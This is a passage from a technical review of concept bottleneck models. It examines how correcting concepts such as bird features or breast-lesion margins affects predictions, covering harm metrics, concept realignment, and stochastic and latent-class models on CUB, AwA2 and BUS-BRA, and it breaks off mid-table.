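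The worst-case models would have looked better on the usual measures. Before any correction, these models had a slightly higher ROC-AUC on all three sources, for example 0.728 against 0.714 on BUS-BRA. To see how choosing by harm would affect diagnoses, Lai and colleagues corrected two fields per case and picked between the two kinds of model, once by lowest harm and once by lowest loss after correction. With linear label predictors on BUS-BRA, the models picked by harm fixed about 26 fewer wrong diagnoses per 1,000 cases than those picked by loss, and made about 7 fewer right ones wrong.

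A weaker response does not explain the whole clinical result. In one test, the researchers rescaled both models to cause the same amount of harm on separate data, set at the level the less harmful model caused at its own best scale. With linear label predictors on BUS-BRA, the average-case model's loss after correction was still 0.022 lower than the other model's. With a small neural network as the label predictor, there was no clear difference. For about a tenth of the corrections, the two kinds of model also moved the score in opposite directions, which rescaling cannot reproduce.

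Worst-case training did the most harm on lesions that the average-case model had described poorly, which are the ones where a radiologist has most to correct. On BUS-BRA, when the average-case model got at most a third of the fields right, worst-case training raised the loss after correction by 0.141. When the average-case model got more than two thirds right, the loss was 0.011 lower with worst-case training, a difference small enough to be chance.

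Poor descriptions were common. For every BUS-BRA field, always giving the most common value would have been right more often than the average-case models were. They predicted the exact combination of margin features in 27% of cases, while the most common combination accounted for 60%. Bunnell and colleagues' concept detector was much better, with ROC-AUCs between 0.84 and 0.92 for four of their five concepts, although each concept had only two possible values. Given the pattern across well and badly described lesions, worst-case training might do little harm to a model that good.

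### The penalty on harmful steps, measured again

Lai and colleagues then repeated the CUB experiment that tested the penalty on harmful steps, using 80 newly generated sets of 50 concepts. They compared models trained with only the fully corrected loss to models trained with both that loss and the penalty. The table shows the effect of adding the penalty, after adjusting for over- or underconfidence.

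| Measure | Change with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Harmful paths | −39.5 points |
| Largest partial harm | −0.0039 |
| Accuracy before correction | −0.06 points |
| NLL before correction | +0.0049 |
| NLL after some corrections | +0.0047 |
| NLL after all corrections | +0.0054 |

The first three rows closely match the original results. Verghese and colleagues did not report the NLL, which was higher with the penalty in all 80 concept sets at every stage of correction. Accuracy barely changed, but the models gave the right species slightly less probability.

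Almost all of the extra loss was there before anyone corrected a concept. This is clearest without the confidence adjustment, where the loss at each model's worst point along the correction paths was 0.0069 higher with the penalty than without it. The penalised model's harm was still 0.0042 lower, but only because its starting loss was 0.0111 higher. These differences are all small, and the extra loss was about as large as the harm the penalty removed.

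To isolate how the score responds to corrections, the researchers froze the starting predictions and trained only the weights that determine that response. Models trained with the penalty kept 8.5% of the harm from a first correction and 9.3% of the useful gain. The researchers then rescaled both kinds of model to cause equal harm on separate data, and average harm, gain and loss all agreed to within 0.0005 nat. Individual answers still differed. When each concept had its own scale, about 12% of corrections helped under one model and hurt under the other.

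Rescaling also worked for models trained in the ordinary way, where the starting points can differ. The researchers multiplied the unpenalised models' responses by a single number, typically about 0.13, which discarded most of each correction. The rescaled models matched the penalised models' largest partial harm and had a lower loss before, during and after correction.

### Why some harm is unavoidable

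Even a perfect label predictor does some harm when someone corrects its concepts. Suppose that 10% of lesions with smooth margins are malignant, and that a model uncertain about the margin gives each of them a 30% chance of malignancy. When a radiologist enters "smooth", the model should lower this to 10%. The loss then falls by 0.25 for each benign lesion and rises by 1.10 for each malignant one. Averaged over all these lesions, the gain is 0.23 and the harm is 0.11. The only way to avoid the harm is to change the prediction by less than the evidence warrants, which would reduce the gain by more than it reduces the harm.

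Lai and colleagues prove a general version. Among all models with the same starting point, the best possible predictor has the largest difference between gain and harm. Any model that does less harm than this predictor must also have less gain, by at least the same amount. Real models may do more harm than the best possible predictor, so developers can sometimes reduce harm without losing gain. But they cannot tell from harm figures alone when they have reduced it too far.

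The penalty on harmful steps can push a model past that point because it applies to each image separately. In the smooth-margin example, it would penalize the model for every malignant lesion, even though the correction lowers the average loss. This happened often on CUB. In the models trained with the penalty, 83% of the penalty remaining on the training images came from steps that lowered the average loss. The share was 40% in models trained without it, so the penalty's effect on the models cannot be the only reason such steps are penalized.

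In a small synthetic example with three concepts, the best linear label predictor's average loss already fell at every correction step. Adding the per-image penalty made its predictions worse, and at a weight of 10 the predictor gave every case a probability of one half, regardless of the concepts. Penalizing rises in the average loss instead left the best predictor unchanged, which suggests that this penalty is a better design.

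It may also be worth giving the original penalty a lower weight than the 100 that Verghese and colleagues used. In a retrained series, weights of 1 and 3 achieved 10% and 28% of the reduction in the largest partial harm, with no detectable rise in the loss after some corrections. Weights of 10 or more raised that loss. Simply training on partly corrected images lowered it by 0.005 to 0.007 but did not reduce the largest partial harm.

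### Results that change with the starting prediction

IntCEM is a concept embedding model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained on simulated series of corrections. Lai and colleagues also compared it with an ordinary concept embedding model on BUS-BRA, after rescaling both to cause equal harm on separate data.

| Starting predictions | Loss after correction, IntCEM minus ordinary model |
|---|---|
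| The ordinary model's | +0.043 |
| IntCEM's | −0.049 |
| Each model's own | −0.314 |

Each model's corrections work better from its own starting predictions, as expected, because a model learns its response to corrections together with those predictions. A reader who saw only one of the first two rows could conclude that training on corrections had made them either more or less useful, depending on the row.

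The last row compares the models as a clinic would use them, apart from the rescaling. IntCEM does far better, with a loss 0.314 lower, but 0.300 of that gap existed before any correction, so the result is weak evidence of how well IntCEM uses a radiologist's help. Before correction, the ordinary model's loss was 0.98 and IntCEM's was 0.68. Giving every lesion a 50% chance of malignancy would have scored 0.69, much better than the ordinary model. On CUB, IntCEM's share of harmful paths was 12.6 points lower, but its loss after some corrections was 0.012 higher, mostly because its uncorrected predictions were worse.

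The same problem affects the comparison of worst-case and average-case training, since all 21 results use the average-case model's start. When the researchers rescaled both models and used the worst-case model's start instead, worst-case training did better on BUS-BRA with a neural network as the label predictor. The other comparisons were inconclusive. With each model's own start, the linear models showed no clear difference after rescaling. The 21 results are therefore weak evidence that a hospital should avoid worst-case training, though they are good evidence that lower harm can hide a loss of useful gain.

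The 21 comparisons also share images and models, so they are not independent. Results varied between training runs. When the researchers trained and tested on the private images, the change in loss ranged from −0.007 to +0.025 across the six seeds.

One test used 281 BUS-BRA images from 146 cases that played no part in developing the models. After rescaling, the average-case model's loss was 0.008 lower, with a 95% interval for the reduction of −0.001 to +0.021. This is consistent with the main result, but also with no difference.

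An oracle made all of these corrections on existing images, so the results do not show which fields a radiologist would check, how long that would take or whether the patient would get a better diagnosis. Zhong and colleagues tested their system in a setting closer to clinical use, with eight radiologists. Both junior and senior readers caught more malignant lesions with its help. A similar study in which radiologists could change the concepts would test whether the gains that Lai and colleagues measured hold in practice.

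### Whether the concepts were the reasons

The audit measures whether corrections help, not whether the model relied on the displayed concepts. Like the invented crow classifier, an ultrasound model could base its predictions mostly on unnamed information and still improve when someone corrects it. These concept embedding models can carry such information because they use 16 numbers for each concept. Measuring its influence would take a separate test, like the one in which Debot and Marra cut off the unnamed channel.

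The audit also does not check where in the image the encoder found its evidence. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) examined this on another set of breast scans. Its ordinary concept bottleneck model detected concepts moderately well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.741. But for concepts that describe the lesion, such as its shape and margin, only about 15% of the activation fell within the lesion area.

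Tonmoy and colleagues then used outlines of the lesions during training to reward activation inside them. The share of activation inside the lesion area rose to about 82%, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.771 for the concepts and from 0.869 to 0.892 for the diagnosis. Some of the rise to 82% was to be expected, because training rewarded the same quantity that the test measured. When they shrank the training outlines slightly, the share rose further, to 88%, but the ROC-AUC for the diagnosis fell to 0.853. The location of the activation also shows only roughly which part of the scan the network used, because each point on the network's map summarises a wider patch.

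Such a check could still catch errors that the audit misses. If an encoder predicts an indistinct margin because of tissue elsewhere in the scan, and the margin happens to be indistinct, the radiologist has nothing to correct.

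## A network that revises the remaining concepts after a correction

The corrections described so far change only the concepts that someone checks. If a birdwatcher enters "white wing", the model keeps the encoder's value for "white belly", even though the two features often occur together. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this makes poor use of a person's time. They add a small network that revises the unchecked concepts after each correction, so that the person has fewer left to check.

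The revised values are more accurate on average, but the explanation now contains values that did not come directly from the image and that no person has checked.

### From one correction to the next

Singhi and colleagues call the procedure concept realignment. It has five steps:

1. The encoder predicts all the concepts from the image.
2. A selection rule picks the concept whose probability is closest to one half, and a person enters its true value. In the experiments, an oracle does this.
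3. The realignment network takes the whole list of values, including the person's entry, and predicts every concept again.
4. The program restores the person's entry in case the network changed it.
5. The label predictor computes its answer from the revised list, and the selection rule uses the same list to choose the next concept.

Step 4 locks the person's values. If $S_t$ is the set of concepts entered after $t$ corrections, $\tilde{c}_t$ is the list that the network receives and $v$ is the network, the revised value of concept $i$ is

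$$u(\tilde{c}_t)^{(i)} = \begin{cases} v(\tilde{c}_t)^{(i)} & i \notin S_t \\ \tilde{c}_t^{(i)} & i \in S_t. \end{cases}$$

The network has one to three hidden layers and never receives the image. After each correction, it starts again from the encoder's original values and all the person's corrections so far. Singhi and colleagues also tried feeding the network its own previous output and using a recurrent network that tracks the order of corrections, but neither worked better.

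In the basic version, the encoder and label predictor are already trained and stay fixed. Training simulates a series of $T$ corrections for each image and compares the revised values with the concept annotations $c$ after each one:

$$\mathcal{L}(u) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}\big(u(\tilde{c}_t),\, c\big).$$

The cross-entropy, CE, is low when the revised values assign high probability to the annotations. This loss does not use the class label, and the method needs no annotations beyond those used to train the original model.

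Much of the benefit comes from using the revised values to choose which concept to ask about next. Once a correction to "white wing" has made the network more certain about "white belly", the person can use the next correction on a concept that the wing does not reveal. When Singhi and colleagues chose concepts using the encoder's original values instead, realignment still helped, but much less.

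### Fewer corrections for the same accuracy

The table shows how many corrections a sequentially trained model needed to reach each target. Each correction sets one of the 28 attribute groups on CUB, or one of 85 separate attributes on AwA2.

| Target | With realignment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, concept loss cut tenfold | 11 | 23 |
| CUB, 93.9% species accuracy | about 16 | about 24 |
| AwA2, concept loss cut tenfold | about 16 | more than 60 |
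| AwA2, 98% accuracy | 12 | 19 |

This model reaches the 93.9% accuracy on CUB when every group has been corrected. The gains look smaller when averaged over the whole series of corrections. Singhi and colleagues' totals work out to an average accuracy of about 90% with realignment and 88% without it on CUB, and 98.8% and 98.4% on AwA2. Both models are near their maximum accuracy for much of the series, which leaves little room for a difference.

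Realignment helped less on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces for which the researchers used only eight concepts. Total concept loss over the series fell by about 4%, and accuracy stayed below 38% even with every concept corrected. Singhi and colleagues blame the small number of concepts and their noisy labels. With a jointly trained model, total concept loss on CelebA fell by 42% but average accuracy rose by only about a tenth of a point, so better concept values do not guarantee better answers.

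The network's performance also depends on the order of corrections it saw in training. When an oracle corrected concepts in random order, a network trained with the uncertainty rule did notably worse than one trained on random orders. People who choose which concepts to edit, as Bogani and colleagues' participants did, may follow neither order.

A simpler method gives some independent support for the idea. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, replaced each unchecked concept with the average of the most similar concepts that an oracle had corrected. When they based similarity on how often concepts occurred together in the training labels, accuracy on CUB improved, mainly when the oracle had corrected between 20% and 80% of the groups. When they based it on the models' internal representations, accuracy fell by up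 to 10%. Filling in concepts can therefore lower accuracy if the program has learned the wrong relationships.

### What a revised value is evidence of

There is a good case that realignment makes the explanation more faithful. The revised values match the annotations better, and the label predictor computes its answer from them. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a reader with the weights could reproduce the decision from the revised values. Realignment can also remove contradictions, such as a corrected "red wing" beside a "black wing" still at 0.9. Singhi and colleagues conclude that more accurate concepts make the final decision more interpretable.

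The main objection is that the realignment network receives only concept values, so it cannot use the image to check the belly. If it raises "white belly" after a person enters "white wing", the new value reflects what usually accompanies a white wing. A reader who sees both concepts may think two observations support the answer, when the second is largely an inference from the first.

As a medical example of such an association, Raman and colleagues mention that patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices. If a radiologist enters "lung lesion", a network could therefore raise the value for a device that is not on the X-ray. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) spreads corrections using a single function of the image, concepts and label, so the image can still count against such an inference.

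However, the encoder's original value may also be an inference. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) built a bird model in which each concept score came from a single small patch of the photograph. With species-level labels, the patch behind a body concept lay near the right part of the body in only 18% of cases, because the model often used the head instead. With labels for each photograph, the share was 46%. When they blurred the relevant body part in photographs given to a concept embedding model, the concept's probability fell by just 0.034 on average, compared with 0.017 when they blurred a random area.

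In such models, realignment may replace one inference with a better one. This weakens the objection but does not remove it. Developers can train an encoder to look at the right part of an image, as Tonmoy and colleagues did with breast scans, but they cannot do this for a network that never receives the image.

### A bird with white wings and a dark belly

Suppose 30% of the birds in a dataset have white bellies, but 90% of the white-winged birds do. For one photograph, the encoder gives "white wing" a value of 0.3 and "white belly" a value of 0.2. A birdwatcher sees that the wing is white and sets "white wing" to 1.

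Among white-winged birds, the odds of a white belly are 9 to 1. The encoder's probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for birds in general, so its reading of the image multiplies the odds by 0.58. If that reading depends only on the belly, the combined odds are 9 × 0.58, or about 5.25, so a well-trained network should raise the probability of "white belly" from 0.2 to 0.84.

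Of every 100 white-winged birds with these encoder values, 84 have white bellies and 16 have dark ones. The table shows how the revision affects the loss on the belly concept.

| Actual belly | Birds | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 84 | 1.61 | 0.17 |
| Dark | 16 | 0.22 | 1.83 |
| Average | 100 | 1.39 | 0.44 |

The revision cuts the average loss by about two thirds. But for the 16 birds with dark bellies, correcting the wing value causes the network to replace a correct belly value with a wrong one.

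The person is also less likely to check the wrong value next, because the selection rule favours values near one half, and 0.84 is further from one half than 0.2. Singhi and colleagues want the rule to skip concepts that the network can infer, since this saves corrections. But when the network infers a concept wrongly for an unusual bird, the rule makes the person less likely to check that concept.

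Singhi and colleagues average their results over whole test sets, so the results do not show how often this happens. Their examples of individual birds include a crested auklet that needed fewer than half as many corrections with realignment. A fuller test would also count the right values that became wrong and report them separately for birds with unusual combinations of features.

### Filling in the species' description

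Species-level labels on CUB give the network a shortcut. Since all photographs of a species have the same labels, the probability that concept $j$ is labelled present, given the values the network receives, is

$$P(c_j = 1 \mid \tilde{c}) = \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{c})\, m_{yj},$$

where $m_{yj}$ is 1 if the label for species $y$ includes the concept and 0 otherwise. The training loss is lowest when the network outputs this probability. The best possible network therefore behaves as if it estimated the species first and then filled in that species' concepts, even if no part of it explicitly represents a species. The label predictor then uses those concepts to predict the species, which makes the explanation partly circular.

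Encoders can take the same shortcut. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels match the annotations for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A lower concept loss on CUB can therefore mean that the values describe a typical member of the species better, without describing the photograph any better.

The evidence on how far the realignment network uses this shortcut is only indirect. In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) built a different network that revises concepts, and searched for small sets of concepts from which it could reconstruct the rest. For 166 of CUB's 200 species, they found sets, averaging about 8 of the 112 concepts, that preserved the full model's performance on both concepts and species in validation data. So a few concept values can be enough to fill in almost all the others.

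The differences between datasets also fit this account. The gains were largest on CUB and AwA2, and Marcou and colleagues note that AwA2's concept profiles are also tied to the class. The gains were smallest on CelebA, whose annotations describe individual images. But the network had only eight concepts on CelebA, so this comparison is weak evidence.

The shortcut is particularly risky for birds that differ from the rest of their species, such as CUB's few black terns with white underparts. Because the species-level labels ignore such variation, the oracle never enters "white underparts" for a black tern during training. If a birdwatcher correctly enters that value, the best possible network for the training data would rule out black terns and revise the other concepts to fit species with white underparts. A real network might make smaller revisions, but it could still replace several correct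 values with wrong ones.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) would allow a direct test. It contains 38,400 generated images of birds with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best concept model tested. A concept bottleneck model predicted exactly the same concepts for the yellow-crowned jay as for a normal blue jay.

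These tests did not include a realignment network. Researchers could add one, correct only the crown and see what happens to the values for the jay's other features. Those values should stay the same, because only the crown has changed. If they moved towards the values for a species that normally has a yellow crown, that would be strong evidence that the network was filling in concepts from the species.

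Training on labels for each photograph would remove the exact shortcut, but might not make the values reliable. In Bader and colleagues' tests, ordinary concept bottleneck models trained this way recognised the swapped attribute even less often than those trained on species-level labels. The rate was 32.8% rather than 40.8% with independent training, and 27.1% rather than 34.3% with joint training. The labels for individual photographs are noisy, which may have contributed to the poor results.

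### Locking what a person has entered

Singhi and colleagues' lock prevents the network from changing values that a person has entered. Most white-winged birds have white bellies, but if the birdwatcher also checks the belly and enters "dark", the network cannot change that entry back. It can then revise the other concepts in response to both entries.

Locking a corrected value also preserves it when the correction is wrong. The oracle in training is never wrong, so the network has no examples of wrong corrections to learn from, and a mistake about the wing can spread to the belly and tail. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that when models had learned from noisy labels, even slight errors in the corrections caused a marked additional loss. Those experiments did not involve realignment, which could make the problem worse by spreading each error. Users therefore need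 a way to undo a correction, and the program should then recalculate all the values that depended on it.

Another gap is that the network could change a value that a person has checked and left alone. In Singhi and colleagues' procedure, the program asks about one concept at a time and locks the answer, even if it agrees with the encoder. In an interface where people edit freely, they may agree with a value and move on without clicking anything, so the value isn't locked. A button to confirm values would prevent this but require more clicks.

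Sui and colleagues extend some protection to the encoder's own values. Their network learns which concepts tend to have the same value, which imply others and which exclude each other. It calculates the final value of concept $j$ as

$$p_j = r_j + a_j\,(e_j - r_j), \qquad a_j = (1-u_j)(1-g_j).$$

Here $e_j$ is the encoder's value, $r_j$ is the value after revision, $u_j$ is the encoder's uncertainty and $g_j$ measures how much evidence the related concepts provide. The encoder's value changes little if the encoder is confident and the related concepts provide little evidence about it.

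In one test on images of white blood cells, Sui and colleagues reversed half the concept values and marked the reversed ones as completely uncertain. The full model classified 76.0% of the cells correctly, compared with 14.7% for a version without the adjustable limits on revision. The limits helped, but the marks had already identified the unreliable values for the model. Sui and colleagues did not compare their model with Singhi and colleagues' network.

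For an unusual bird, the encoder may be confident and right about a concept while the related concepts point the other way. Strong evidence from those concepts makes $g_j$ large, which reduces the weight on the encoder's value. When a value conflicts with well-supported evidence, other parts of the model also allow it to change more and reduce its influence on other concepts. This is sensible when the conflict signals an encoder error, but it also makes the model more likely to change correct values for unusual birds.

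### Marking values as checked or inferred

The program must keep a record of a person's entries to lock them, and it could use the same record to show readers which values a person has checked. Singhi and colleagues use the record only to calculate the revised values, so marking the checked values on the screen remains a proposal. Sui and colleagues calculate the encoder's values and the revised ones separately, which would make it easy to show both.

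For the white-winged bird, such a display might look like this:

| Concept | From the image | Current value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wing | 0.30 | 1.00 | Entered by a person |
| White belly | 0.20 | 0.84 | Inferred after "white wing" |
| Long tail | 0.10 | 0.11 | Inferred, almost unchanged |

The reader can see that the encoder had found little evidence of a white belly and that the current value depends on the wing. If the person had entered several values, the program could rerun the network, leaving out one value at a time, to find which had caused the change. The network is small, so this would take little computation.

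The program could also ask the person to check any value that a revision moves across one half. In the example, this would catch all 16 wrong inferences, but the person would also have to check the 84 birds that the network got right, which would take back some of the time that realignment saves. In a clinic, the extra checking might be worthwhile for findings that could change the treatment.

Sui and colleagues also let a person mark a value as unreliable without supplying the right one. They reversed half the concept values in their test images, and both concept and task accuracy improved as they marked more of the reversed values. This would suit a photograph that doesn't show the bird's belly, since a birdwatcher may know that the model is guessing without knowing the answer. The replacement value still comes from other concepts, so the display should not present it as checked.

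Marks would help only if people paid attention to them. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' study left most wrong values unchanged even when they could edit them. A useful study would show people the same revised explanations with and without marks, include some birds with unusual features, and measure how often people checked an inferred value against the photograph.

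## Spreading a correction through a probability model

Singhi and colleagues' realignment network revises the unchecked concepts after each correction, but it doesn't show how strongly it links one concept to another. Other models represent these links explicitly as a probability distribution over the concepts, usually a separate one for each image. They treat a correction as evidence and use the distribution to update the other concepts.

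In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez built an early autoregressive model, which predicts concepts one after another, each from the image and all the concepts before it. When someone corrects the fortieth concept, the model can easily update the forty-first, but it needs a sampling procedure to update the first thirty-nine. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains later designs as a way to avoid this slow structure.

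*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* trains three networks to score how well an image, its concepts and its label fit together, then searches for the best-fitting combination. On CUB, the model got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of photographs, compared with 39.6% for a concept embedding model. But after its concepts were corrected, it identified the species less accurately than an ordinary concept bottleneck model. One of its networks links the image directly to the label, so corrected concepts have less influence on the predicted species.

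### A normal distribution over concept scores

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a multivariate normal distribution. For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the logits vary together:

$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\, \Sigma(x)\big).$$

The model draws 100 lists of logits from this distribution and turns each list into 0s and 1s. The label predictor receives only the 0s and 1s, which prevents leakage through graded values. The final answer is the average of the predictor's outputs over the 100 lists.

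In this design, the displayed probabilities don't fully explain the decision. If two concepts each have a probability of 0.5, both are present in half of the lists when they always occur together, but in only a quarter when they are independent. A reader also needs the covariances to reproduce the answer.

Suppose a person corrects the concepts in $S$, and the program inserts the logits $\eta'_S$ for them. The mean logits of the unchecked concepts $U$ become

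$$\bar{\mu}_U = \mu_U + \Sigma_{US}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S).$$

With one corrected concept $i$ and one unchecked concept $j$, the logit of $j$ changes by $\Sigma_{ji}/\Sigma_{ii}$ times the change in the logit of $i$.

The person enters only "present" or "absent", so the program has to choose the logit. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule sometimes lowers a logit when the person enters "present", and the formula then pushes related concepts in the wrong direction too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead pick the logits that make the person's answers most probable, as long as each moves in the right direction and together they stay inside a 99% confidence region:

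$$(\eta'_S - \mu_S)^\top \Sigma_{SS}^{-1} (\eta'_S - \mu_S) \le \chi^2_{|S|,\,0.99}.$$

The right-hand side is a threshold that grows with the number of corrected concepts. For a single concept, it limits the logit's movement to 2.58 standard deviations. Moving the logit further toward the person's answer always makes that answer more probable, so the program always moves it the full distance allowed. The size of the change therefore depends on the standard deviation, not on how wrong the encoder was.

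The table compares the confidence-region rule with the exact update, which uses only the fact that the wing is white. Both are applied to the photograph with values of 0.3 for "white wing" and 0.2 for "white belly", assuming that each logit has a standard deviation of 1 and that the correlation between them is 0.6.

| Encoder's value for "white wing" | Change in the belly's mean logit, confidence region | Change in the belly's mean logit, exact |
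|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +1.55 | +0.34 |
| 0.99 | +1.55 | +0.01 |

In the first row, the confidence-region rule raises "white belly" from 0.20 to about 0.54, while the exact update raises it to about 0.26. In the second row, the person only confirms what the encoder had already found, yet the rule changes "white belly" by the same amount.

In tests before any correction, the stochastic model identified 69.9% of the CUB birds, compared with 67.7% for a similar model without the dependence and 69.2% for the autoregressive one. It then improved faster than either over the first corrections. The autoregressive model caught up only when the oracle had corrected nearly every concept, and it took 15 times as long to make predictions.

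Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tried a version with one covariance matrix for all images. It responded less well to corrections on photographs, but a person can inspect its single matrix, whereas the main version has 6,216 separate covariances for every CUB photograph.

### Adding the distribution to a finished model

In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) add a covariance matrix to an already trained model. They freeze the encoder and label predictor and train only a small module that supplies the covariances. In a second version, they also simulate corrections during training. The table gives their results on CUB with one matrix for all images.

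| Model | Accuracy before correction | Average accuracy over all corrections | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dependence | 67.4% | 95.5% | 120 minutes |
| Stochastic, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 96.7% | 136 minutes |
| Post-hoc | 68.4% | 96.8% | 12 minutes |
| Post-hoc, trained on corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 235 minutes |

The 12-minute version lagged behind the model trained from scratch over the first few corrections, which are the ones a person is most likely to make. The averages don't show this lag. Hoffmann and colleagues used only CUB, so it's unclear how well the method would work on other data.

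Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that this would help in healthcare, where a regulator may have approved the original model.

They compared four rules for choosing the inserted logit, a number that the person who clicks "present" never sees. They found no single best rule, but the choice can matter a great deal. For the version trained on corrections, average accuracy was 97.1% when "present" meant a probability close to 1, 93.8% with the confidence region and 90.4% with the percentile rule. Training had used the first rule, which probably explains much of its advantage.

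### Latent classes and an exact update

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, objects that the stochastic model updates the other concepts from a logit nobody observed, because the person reported only that the concept was present. With a normal distribution, the exact update from that report has no simple formula, so Park replaces the distribution.

The new model assumes that each image belongs to one of $K$ hidden groups, called latent classes. Each stands for a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. Within a latent class, the concepts are independent. If $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $k$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ within that class, a list of concepts $c$ has probability

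$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\big(1-p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j}.$$

A correction changes only the class probabilities. If $L_k$ is the probability that class $k$ gives to the person's answers, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi'_k = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}, \qquad P(c_j = 1) = \sum_k \pi'_k\, p_{kj}.$$

Suppose there are two latent classes, equally likely for a certain photograph, and two concepts, A ("black crown") and B ("black throat").

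| Latent class | Probability before | P(A) | P(B) | Probability after confirming A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Before the correction, the probability of B is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. A birdwatcher then confirms A. A has probability 0.9 in the first class and 0.2 in the second, so the probability of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The probability of B then rises to 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.67, without anyone checking the bird's throat.

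If the birdwatcher had found that the crown was not black, B would have fallen to 0.18. If they confirm the black crown but then see that the throat is not black, the two observations cancel, so both classes return to 0.5 and every other concept returns to its original value.

### How much the exact update helps

Park compared average accuracy over a series of corrections that started with the most uncertain concept. The concept labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, come from CLIP.

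| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dependence | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Stochastic | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent-class | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

After five corrections on CUB, the latent-class model identified 96.9% of the birds, against 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for the model without dependence. On both CIFAR sets, the stochastic model's accuracy fell after the first few corrections, while the latent-class model's rose steadily. Park attributes the fall to the fixed push to the corrected logit, which can move other concepts in the wrong direction, an explanation consistent with the white-wing calculation.

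However, the models differ in more than the exact update. Park also trained the latent-class model's label predictor on the true concepts, which makes any model respond better once a person has corrected many concepts. On CIFAR-10, the latent-class model led by 1.5 points, but by only 0.5 when both models had this extra training. When neither had it, the stochastic model was slightly ahead, at 82.95% against 82.68%. Most of the CIFAR-10 gain therefore comes from the extra training. Park did not report the same comparison for CUB.

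Much of the large gain on CUB also comes from the species-level labels. Park reports the probability each model assigned to a photograph's exact list of labels. The average loss was 9.17 nats for the stochastic model and 1.21 for the latent-class model, or a typical probability of about 0.30 for all 112 values at once in the latter. Guessing evenly among the 200 species' lists would give a loss of 5.3 nats. The stochastic model's figure comes from sampling and tends to be too high, but the comparison still suggests that the latent classes have learned the species' lists, or close approximations to them.

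Park shows that a latent class can include several species. One class contains mostly Brewer's blackbirds, along with rusty blackbirds, an American crow and other uniformly black birds from three families. Park concludes that the classes represent appearance, but because the labels are species-level, the classes can capture only differences between species.

The latent classes could also have leaked information from the image to the label. To test for this, Park retrained the models with the concept labels shuffled between images, so that the concepts were unrelated to the images. On CIFAR-100, the latent-class model's accuracy fell to 1%, which is chance level, while the stochastic model's fell to 5%.

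### Answers that may be wrong

An explicit distribution can also account for a person's mistakes. If people answer wrongly a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the probability that someone answers "present" in class $k$ is $(1-\varepsilon)p_{kj} + \varepsilon(1-p_{kj})$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the birdwatcher's answer of "black crown" raises the probability of the first class to 0.70 instead of 0.82, and the probability of "black throat" to 0.59 instead of 0.67.

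Park tested this on CUB by reversing a fifth of the oracle's answers at random. When the models treated every answer as correct, all three averaged 82% to 83%. When they allowed for the error rate, the latent-class model rose to 93.7% and the stochastic model to 84.0%, but the model without dependence fell to 75.5%. The latent-class model gains most because it can compare each answer with the others, so an answer that doesn't fit them has little effect.

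Real errors are harder to handle. Park's models were given the error rate, and the errors were random, whereas people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult concepts. The method also discounts true answers about unusual birds, because a correct report of a rare feature looks much like a mistake.

### Updating the residual as well

Models with a residual need one more update, because a correction can make the answer worse if the residual stays fixed, as Verghese and colleagues showed. Marcou and colleagues include the residual in the normal distribution. If $z_c$ holds the concept logits and $z_r$ the residual logits, then

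$$\begin{bmatrix} z_c \\ z_r \end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{bmatrix} \mu_c \\ \mu_r \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} \Sigma_{cc} & \Sigma_{cr} \\ \Sigma_{rc} & \Sigma_{rr} \end{bmatrix} \right).$$

When a concept is corrected, the same formula now updates both the residual and the unchecked concepts. Marcou and colleagues also add a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's loss for fully corrected concepts.

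In Verghese and colleagues' counterexample, the residual records whether a hidden factor differs from the predicted concept. Correcting the concept from 0 to 1 should therefore raise the residual for some images and lower it for others. A single covariance matrix shared by all images cannot produce both changes, but Marcou and colleagues compute a separate matrix for each image, so their model could in principle learn the right update.

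The table shows accuracy before correction when the models had only 22 of CUB's concepts or 9 of AwA2's.

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
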